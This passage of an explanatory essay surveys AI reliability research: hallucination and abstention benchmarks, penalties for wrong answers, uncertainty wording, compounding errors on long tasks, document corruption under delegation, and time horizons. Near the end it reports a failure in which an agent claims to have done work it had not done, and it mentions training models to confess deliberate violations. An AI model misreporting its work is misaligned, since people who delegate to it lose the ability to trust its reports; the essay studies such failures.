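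The newer model gave 65% fewer wrong answers and only 8% fewer right ones. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, removing the same share of errors would also remove about a third of the right answers. But the 8% figure compares two different models, and the newer one might have known more and withheld some of it. SimpleQA also contains many questions so obscure that a model has almost no idea of the answer, and those are the easiest guesses to avoid. More than half of the answers that gpt-5-thinking-mini did give were still wrong.

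*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of the same trade-off, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13.

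A year later, the top score is 67. The table combines the SimpleQA results with figures for three Claude models from Artificial Analysis (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's description of the current version of the test. The Claude models' shares of wrong answers are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
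| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | AA-Omniscience | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Fable 5.1 got slightly more questions right than Fable 5 but also guessed more, so its score stayed about the same. Fable 5.2 scored about 24 points higher than Fable 5.1. It would still have scored about 64 if it had given wrong answers as often as Fable 5.1 when it did not know. So about 20 of the 24 points came from knowing more, as Yona and colleagues would predict. The comparison is rough because version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy.

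From OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, most of the gain in the benchmark's main score came from guessing less. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined or got partly right. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The extra accuracy added about eight points to the main score, and declining more often added at least eleven. This does not prove that the newer model is better at telling which of its answers are wrong, since a model that answers nearly everything may have some ability to tell and not use it.

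Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current test, at 4%, so it is wrong on at most 4% of all questions. That meets the 5% target in the simulation. Its main score is no higher than 64, so it is right on at most about 66% of questions, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. Carbon may decline to answer many questions it would get right, or it may be able to answer fewer questions correctly.

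A model does not have to be capable to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, comes third with 8%. Kalai and colleagues anticipated this with an example in which a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

### Does reasoning make models less willing to abstain?

Yona and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and co-authors, as evidence that extended reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. They argue that training for reasoning rewards a model for completing a line of argument, so the model rationalizes a wrong answer when it should stop. Zhao and colleagues' results on SimpleQA fit this explanation, since nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

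Reasoning does not always have this effect. The model that declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions was a reasoning model, and GPT-6 Astra achieved its lower hallucination rate at its highest effort setting. Yona and colleagues also cite work in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better while hallucinating more. Longer reasoning can give a model better evidence about whether it is right, but whether it then declines to answer depends largely on what its training rewarded.

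### A penalty that makes guessing a bad bet

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help a model's score.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's answer is right with probability c, its expected score is

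c − (1 − c)k

This is above zero when c/(1 − c) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only when c exceeds some threshold t, the examiner sets

k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) An ordinary test has no penalty, so its threshold is zero and any guess that has a chance of being right raises the expected score.

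The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. AA-Omniscience in effect subtracts one point per error, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable 5.2's answers would score about −29, and Gemini 4 Carbon's would score higher if it got at least about one question in twenty right. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold. A model told about the heavier penalty could decline to answer more often, and a good model could rank first at every threshold.

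Penalizing wrong answers cannot give a model the ability to tell which of its answers are wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and is 60% confident in every answer scores 60 − 40 = 20. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model would score −60 by answering everything, so it should decline every question and score zero. A model with the same knowledge that could tell exactly which of its answers were wrong would decline only those 40 questions and score 60 under either penalty.

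### Matching the words to the model's own uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose a way to avoid the choice between answering and declining. The model should still give its best answer, but word it according to its own uncertainty. They measure that uncertainty by asking the question again several times:

confidence = 1 − (share of the new answers that contradict the first)

Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened in 1932, but four of ten further tries give another year. Its confidence is 0.6, the share of those tries that agree with the first answer. Most readers would take "It opened in 1932" as certain, but they might take "I think it was 1932, but I'm not sure" as about 60% likely, which would match the model's confidence. The paper calls this match faithful uncertainty and scores it as one minus the average gap between how confident the wording sounds and how consistent the answers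 are.

Matching a model's wording to its own confidence is easier than matching it to the truth, because all the information required is inside the model. Current models still do it badly, typically scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 on an adjusted version of the measure, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. On every dataset it tested, token probabilities and disagreement between samples separated right from wrong answers better than the model's wording did. Its system rewrote answers to reflect a corrected confidence score, and the rank correlation between the new wording and that score was above 0.9.

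Yona and colleagues also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. They would call a hedged error "a hypothesis offered for consideration". The user would get as many wrong dates as before, but some would be marked as uncertain.

The proposal fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In the weekday example, a model that always counts 2100 as a leap year has a measured confidence of 100%, so answering "Monday" without hedging counts as perfectly faithful. A majority vote doesn't catch the mistake either, because the model makes it every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed by improving what models know.

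These mistakes seem to be common. Semantic entropy measures almost the same thing as the paper's confidence score, and its average AUROC was 0.79. If right answers were always consistent and wrong ones never were, the AUROC would be 1.0. Faithful wording can convey only the information in the confidence score. Readers may also misunderstand that wording, because "I am confident" in the paper's sense means that the model would probably give the same answer again, whereas most people would take it to mean that the answer is probably right.

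Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that post-training makes models more overconfident than their base versions. If a model learned to settle on a single answer to each question, its confidence score would always be 100%, which would not help identify wrong answers.

### When to search and what to trust

Yona and colleagues argue that a model with a search engine still needs to know its own limits. In their view, tools solve the problem of storing facts, but the model must still decide when to search and what to believe when a page contradicts its memory. They cite several studies in which search agents used tools far more than necessary.

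If a search would correct any error, a model should search whenever the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the search. When a search costs one cent and an error costs a dollar, the model should search unless it is more than 99% sure of its answer. Confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.79 will rarely justify that much certainty, so searching every time is close to the best policy. Knowing which answers are likely to be wrong saves more when searches are slow or expensive, or when errors hardly matter.

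*Beyond Calibration* found that the confidence models stated before answering was too unreliable for deciding when to search. A model would do better to draft an answer first and then judge it, although the draft uses compute even when the model goes on to search.

Repeated mistakes are also a problem when a model searches only if it is uncertain. A model whose training ended before 2023 might answer every time that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain. Its measured uncertainty would be low, so it would not search. A crude rule to look up anything that changes over time would catch the error. Yona and colleagues hope that models that can gauge their own uncertainty will replace such rules, but the rules look safer for facts that may have changed.

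Self-knowledge is more valuable when a model has to decide what to trust. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one date and 10% sure of another, and then finds a page that gives the second. If such pages are right 80% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 for the first date from memory and 4 to 1 for the second from the page. Combined, they are 9 to 4 for the first, or about 69%, so the model should keep its answer. But if memories it holds with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the second date is about 73% likely, and the overconfident model would reject a correction it should accept. Calibration therefore matters as well as discrimination, because the model has to weigh its own confidence against the reliability of the page.

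Ordinary benchmarks don't test this, since they grade only the final answer. Yona and colleagues would also penalize an agent for looking up facts it already knew, or for trusting a source that contradicted those facts, even if its final answer was right. The second penalty needs care because the contradicting source can be correct, as it is in the Messi example.

### Objections to the proposal

Yona and colleagues discuss three objections. One is that work on expressing uncertainty could divert effort from making models more accurate. They reply that developers already have strong reasons to add knowledge, and that the two kinds of work complement each other.

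Users also prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. The paper's answer is that a model can flag one date or one line of code without hedging the rest. That would probably satisfy a programmer, but it does less to change the incentives of a company whose customers choose the chatbot that sounds most confident.

The third objection is the most serious because, if it is right, the problem is not inherently hard. Models may already represent internally whether a statement is true, so researchers would only need better ways to read that representation. Researchers have tried to read it with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. Yona and colleagues reply that probes tend to work poorly on kinds of questions they were not trained on, and that some false answers look confident even in the model's internal activity. They add that OpenAI researchers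 trained models to confess to deliberate violations, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations.

This is good evidence that current methods miss something, but it can't show that better methods are impossible. Yona and colleagues present the limit as a conjecture and accept that better probes may ease the trade-off. If a fact is absent from both the model and its sources, no probe could identify the right answer, but a probe might still detect that the model was guessing.

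### When more than one answer is right

The paper excludes ambiguous questions, for which common measures of uncertainty can overstate or understate how uncertain a model is. A model asked ten times when the first Harry Potter film came out might give the British release date six times and the date of the London premiere four times. The entropy is the same as for a model whose answers split six to four between a right date and a wrong one. A system that relied on entropy would hedge or search, even though the model can give both dates correctly.

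Another model might give the release date all ten times. Its answers would have zero entropy, and it would answer without expressing doubt even if the user wanted the premiere date. In both cases, the level of agreement among the answers doesn't show whether they are wrong.

Yona and colleagues recognize that a single confidence figure is not enough, and list tracing the source of uncertainty as an open problem. The source matters because users should respond differently to "It depends on what you meant" than to "I do not recall." Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition of reducible uncertainty leads to one test, which is to specify one reading of the question and sample again. If the answers now agree, the ambiguity caused the earlier disagreement, and the model should ask the user which reading is right. The test works only for readings someone has thought of, so a model that always assumes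 the question means the release date would have no reason to try it.

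## Does reliability improve when models are given harder work?

A new model usually makes fewer mistakes on any given task than the model it replaces. Its users may still see as many failures as before, because they give it harder tasks. Someone who once asked a chatbot for a single spreadsheet formula might now ask an agent to build the whole spreadsheet. If the formula was wrong one time in five and the spreadsheet is now wrong one time in five, the model has improved a lot, but the user's requests still fail just as often.

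The argument applies most to tasks that people hand to a model without fully checking the results. It doesn't depend on any limit to what models can do. The user could avoid most of the failures by going back to single formulas, but would lose most of the better model's benefits.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, every step must be right, and the model gets each one wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that the whole task succeeds is

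(1 − e)ⁿ

A model that gets 99% of steps right will therefore complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

The 37% figure recurs because success depends almost entirely on e × n, the average number of errors per task. To succeed as often on a task twice as long, a model must halve its error rate per step.

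The reliability users experience depends on how quickly they lengthen their tasks. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5%. Success on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 61%. If users move to 200 steps, success stays at 37%, and if they move to 400, it falls to 13% despite the lower error rate.

Strict standards are much harder to meet. To finish 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, a model can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

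### Easy questions, every time

Long tasks consist largely of easy steps, so it matters whether models get easy things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested this by giving 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related questions.

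The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when they needed only one success in several tries. When they had to be right every time across a family of prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) attributes the top score of 92.4% to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of this drop follows from arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right will get four in a row right only 89% of the time.

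The prompts also make models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year got it wrong at least once in four tries. Multiplying these error rates over the steps of a real task would therefore exaggerate how often the task fails. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols.

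### When the error rate is not constant

The formula assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, but an agent can recover from a mistake, for example by reading an error message and fixing its code. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, a 1% error rate effectively falls to 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes models' ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Voting on each step can also lower the error rate, as it did when a small model solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi.

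A model can recover from a mistake only if something reveals it, as when a program crashes. A wrong date in the middle of a report produces no such signal.

The formula also assumes that every task is equally risky. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% the formula gives. Doubling the length to 200 steps reduces this only to 51%, because most of the error-prone tasks already fail at 100 steps. For such a model, choosing tasks it can do reliably matters much more than keeping tasks short.

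In other cases the formula overestimates the success rate. If errors become more frequent as the text gets longer, or if one mistake leads to others, the success rate falls faster than the error rate on short tasks would suggest.

### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors build up in office work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. It uses real documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, plus related files the model doesn't need.

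Nobody had to write model answers, because every edit has an inverse:

1. The model receives a document and an instruction, such as to split a charity's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense.
2. In a new session, it receives the result and the opposite instruction, to merge the files into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the final document with the original. A perfect model would return the same content.

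The comparison depends on the field. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, so it doesn't penalize writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g, but it heavily penalizes writing 800 g. Ten consecutive round trips make 20 edits.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows how much of the original document remained on average for the three best models and for the much older GPT-4o.

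| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Python code was the only field in which most models met this standard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

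Individual documents typically survived several round trips almost intact and then lost 10% or more in a single one, although the averages suggest slow decay. These critical failures caused about 80% of the total damage. Better models had these failures later and less often.

Fewer runs had a critical failure than the constant-rate formula predicts. GPT-5.4 had one in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. At that rate, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the formula predicts 49%, but the actual figure was 38%. Some documents and edits were probably easy for the models throughout, as in the example of the model that never errs on half its tasks. The benchmark also repeated edits once it had used them all, and a model that had managed an edit once was likely to manage it again.

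Reliability fell as documents got longer. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered preservation by about 0.7 points after two edits and by 3.6 points after 20.

### Why tools did not help

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by an average of 6 percentage points after 20 edits. This is surprising because a program can change one line and leave the rest of a document alone, whereas a model without tools has to write out the whole document again at every edit.

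Laban and colleagues caution that they tested a basic set-up, not an optimized agent. The models often ignored code execution, the tool that would have helped most. GPT-4.1 ran code for only 10% of its edits and usually wrote out the file instead, so it had the same chance to corrupt the document as before and much more text to read. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and lost only about 3 points. The benchmark leaves out edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a table, because Laban and colleagues wanted tasks that require understanding the text.

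The result shows that offering tools does not guarantee reliability. Cheng and colleagues found the same in mathematics, where a model's score fell after they made Python available. Tools might still help with editing, since a better agent could copy the original file, change only the relevant lines and compare the two versions before finishing. The person delegating the work could make the same comparison, though it is harder when an edit reorganizes the whole document.

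All 19 models are now at least several months old, and progress in this area has been fast. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, sixteen months later, scored 71.5%. This large improvement on fixed tasks is consistent with the delegation argument. Whether users lose less of their documents depends on whether they still ask for the same 20 edits.

### Mistakes that vary and mistakes that repeat

If a model fails at a long task, trying again may help, but only if it would do something different the second time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of this kind. They split it into two parts:

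error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, which counts as 1, and no counts as 0. A model that says yes on 70% of tries has an average answer of 0.7. Its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the two add up to its error rate, 0.30. Variance makes up 70% of the error, a share that Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence. (They mostly use a different measure of distance, but squared error gave similar results.)

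The textbook version of this formula has a third term, irreducible noise, for questions whose answers are uncertain. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero. This is reasonable for exam questions with one correct answer, but it means their results cannot show how much uncertainty is irreducible. If the answer key is wrong, the formula counts the error of a model that always gives the true answer entirely as bias.

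The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now obsolete. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software issues from SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

Variance made up a larger share of models' error on questions where they reasoned for longer. Hard questions might simply produce both long reasoning and inconsistent answers, so Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer half was clearly less consistent but about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, the same was true of attempts with more actions.

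Longer reasoning does not necessarily cause inconsistency. When the researchers let the models reason for longer, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long answer may be a sign that the model went wrong on that attempt, in which case stopping it earlier would not help.

### What larger models got wrong

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose, although Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy.

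Variance can account for a growing share of a model's error without the model becoming less reliable. In the yes-or-no example, a model that is right on 10% of tries has a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09, so variance is 10% of its error. If it improves to being right on 70% of tries, variance rises to 70% of its error, but its error rate falls by two thirds. On the hardest questions, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so most of their remaining error came from inconsistency.

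When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers by o4-mini to GPQA questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. In the yes-or-no example, averaging ten answers would cut the total error from 0.30 to about 0.11 for the better model, but only from 0.90 to about 0.82 for the worse one.

An agent that acts in the world often can't use this remedy because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, it usually can't return the world to its earlier state and try again. Ten agents can each write a refund policy and a vote can choose between them, but once an agent has sent customers the wrong refunds, further attempts won't recover the money. Extra compute is therefore most useful for work an agent can do in a copy of the real system, such as a test version of a database, before anything takes effect.

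### Fixed tasks get easier

The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

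This rise over 13 months is strong evidence against the idea that small errors will keep long, realistic work out of reach. It does not refute the delegation argument, which is compatible with any fixed set of tasks getting easier. A client who sent Fable 5.2 every project in the index, which would not have been sensible in October 2025, would still receive inadequate work 59% of the time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five.

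*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the test has few tasks that long and the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

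A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, is much shorter when the required rate is higher. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If GPT-5's error rate had been constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes, a third of its 50% horizon. The shorter actual figure suggests that GPT-5 sometimes failed at short tasks for reasons that had little to do with length, so a user could not make it reliable just by giving it shorter tasks.

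If a model's error rate stayed constant throughout a task, its 99% horizon (the length of task it completes 99% of the time) would be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. For a law firm that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred, the model would be much less useful than the 12-hour figure suggests.

### What the length of a task measures

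The hours in a time horizon are an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

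The human times are uncertain too, since they leave out failed attempts and are sometimes based on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in these times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than the horizon of any one model.

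METR released new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

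Those results concern the kind of task rather than its length. Open-ended tasks often have no check that lets an agent find and fix its mistakes, so a model that can work on software for days may still fail at an hour-long task that requires judging arguments.

### Do people choose harder work?

The delegation argument is partly a claim about people, and there is less evidence about them than about models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are giving agents increasingly complex tasks, which supports that part of the argument. But the agents are also succeeding at those tasks more often, so reliability has improved there even though the work has become harder.

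OpenAI's researchers are unusually good at judging what an agent can do and at checking its code. People with less expertise may be worse at choosing tasks for it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of a broader group of users, in which the share of interactions where people delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. This increase does not show that the tasks were harder.

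Agents still often fail at long tasks in real research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

Time horizons on real work also look much shorter than those on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons that the same models' benchmark scores would imply. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These METR horizons were estimated rather than measured, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier, which is plausible, since benchmark tasks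 come with complete instructions while a colleague's request may depend on a conversation from last week.

Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Someone who used those scores to decide what to delegate could easily choose work that is too hard for the models.

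OpenAI's evidence that success rises even as tasks get harder counts against the strongest form of the delegation argument, which says users always cancel out a model's gains by giving it harder work. A weaker form is more likely to be right, in which people give models harder work until the failures become unacceptable, so they never see the near-perfect reliability they could have on last year's tasks.

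### When a worker delegates too much

The person who decides to delegate often has less to lose from a failure than someone else does. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The worker weighs the benefit of success and the loss from failure against the effort required. The employer has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

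In the main example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer bears 30% of the cost of effort. Working alone, the worker succeeds 75% of the time. Suppose doing the task takes effort worth 1, delegating it takes none, and checking is pointless because the worker can't spot the AI's mistakes.

| The AI's success rate | What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
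|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Works alone | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 70% | Delegates | 70% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 80% | Delegates | 80% | 5.2 | 8.8 |

With the weaker AI, delegating would lower the chance of success by ten percentage points. Success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure, so delegating would reduce the worker's expected payoff by 1.4, which is more than the effort saved. With the better AI, the loss is only 0.7, so the worker delegates. Although the AI has improved, the task now fails more often. The employer is worse off even though the worker judged the AI's accuracy correctly and acted rationally.

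The loss disappears once the AI is better than the worker. In this example, more capable AI first reduces reliability and then increases it.

Checking can make the combination better than either one alone. If the AI succeeds with probability a, the worker succeeds with probability w, and the worker catches a share c of the AI's mistakes and redoes those tasks, the chance of success is

a + (1 − a) × c × w

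With a = 65%, w = 75% and c = 80%, the result is 86%. Workers who are good at spotting mistakes therefore gain most from AI, and those who are bad at it may do worse work than before. Small differences between workers can also have large effects, because in the basic model it is best to delegate either every task of a given kind or none.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 44.7% of cases alone and in 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone matched it in 36.8%. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. The model would predict this pattern for a worker who checks too little, but the fall in accuracy amounts to only two patients, and Huang and colleagues do not present the example as a test of the model.

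The basic model also assumes that the worker's task is fixed, whereas real workers can respond to a better AI by taking on harder tasks. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on AI advice more for harder tasks, even where the advice was less accurate. They find that employers can encourage checking by rewarding it directly, if they can observe it.

In the model, more effort always finds more mistakes, but some mistakes are hard to notice. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used them to identify 23 kinds of failure in delegated work, such as an agent claiming to have done something it had not. They then described such failures to 73 experienced users. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than those who had not,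 so users may be least prepared for mistakes in kinds of work they have only just begun to delegate.
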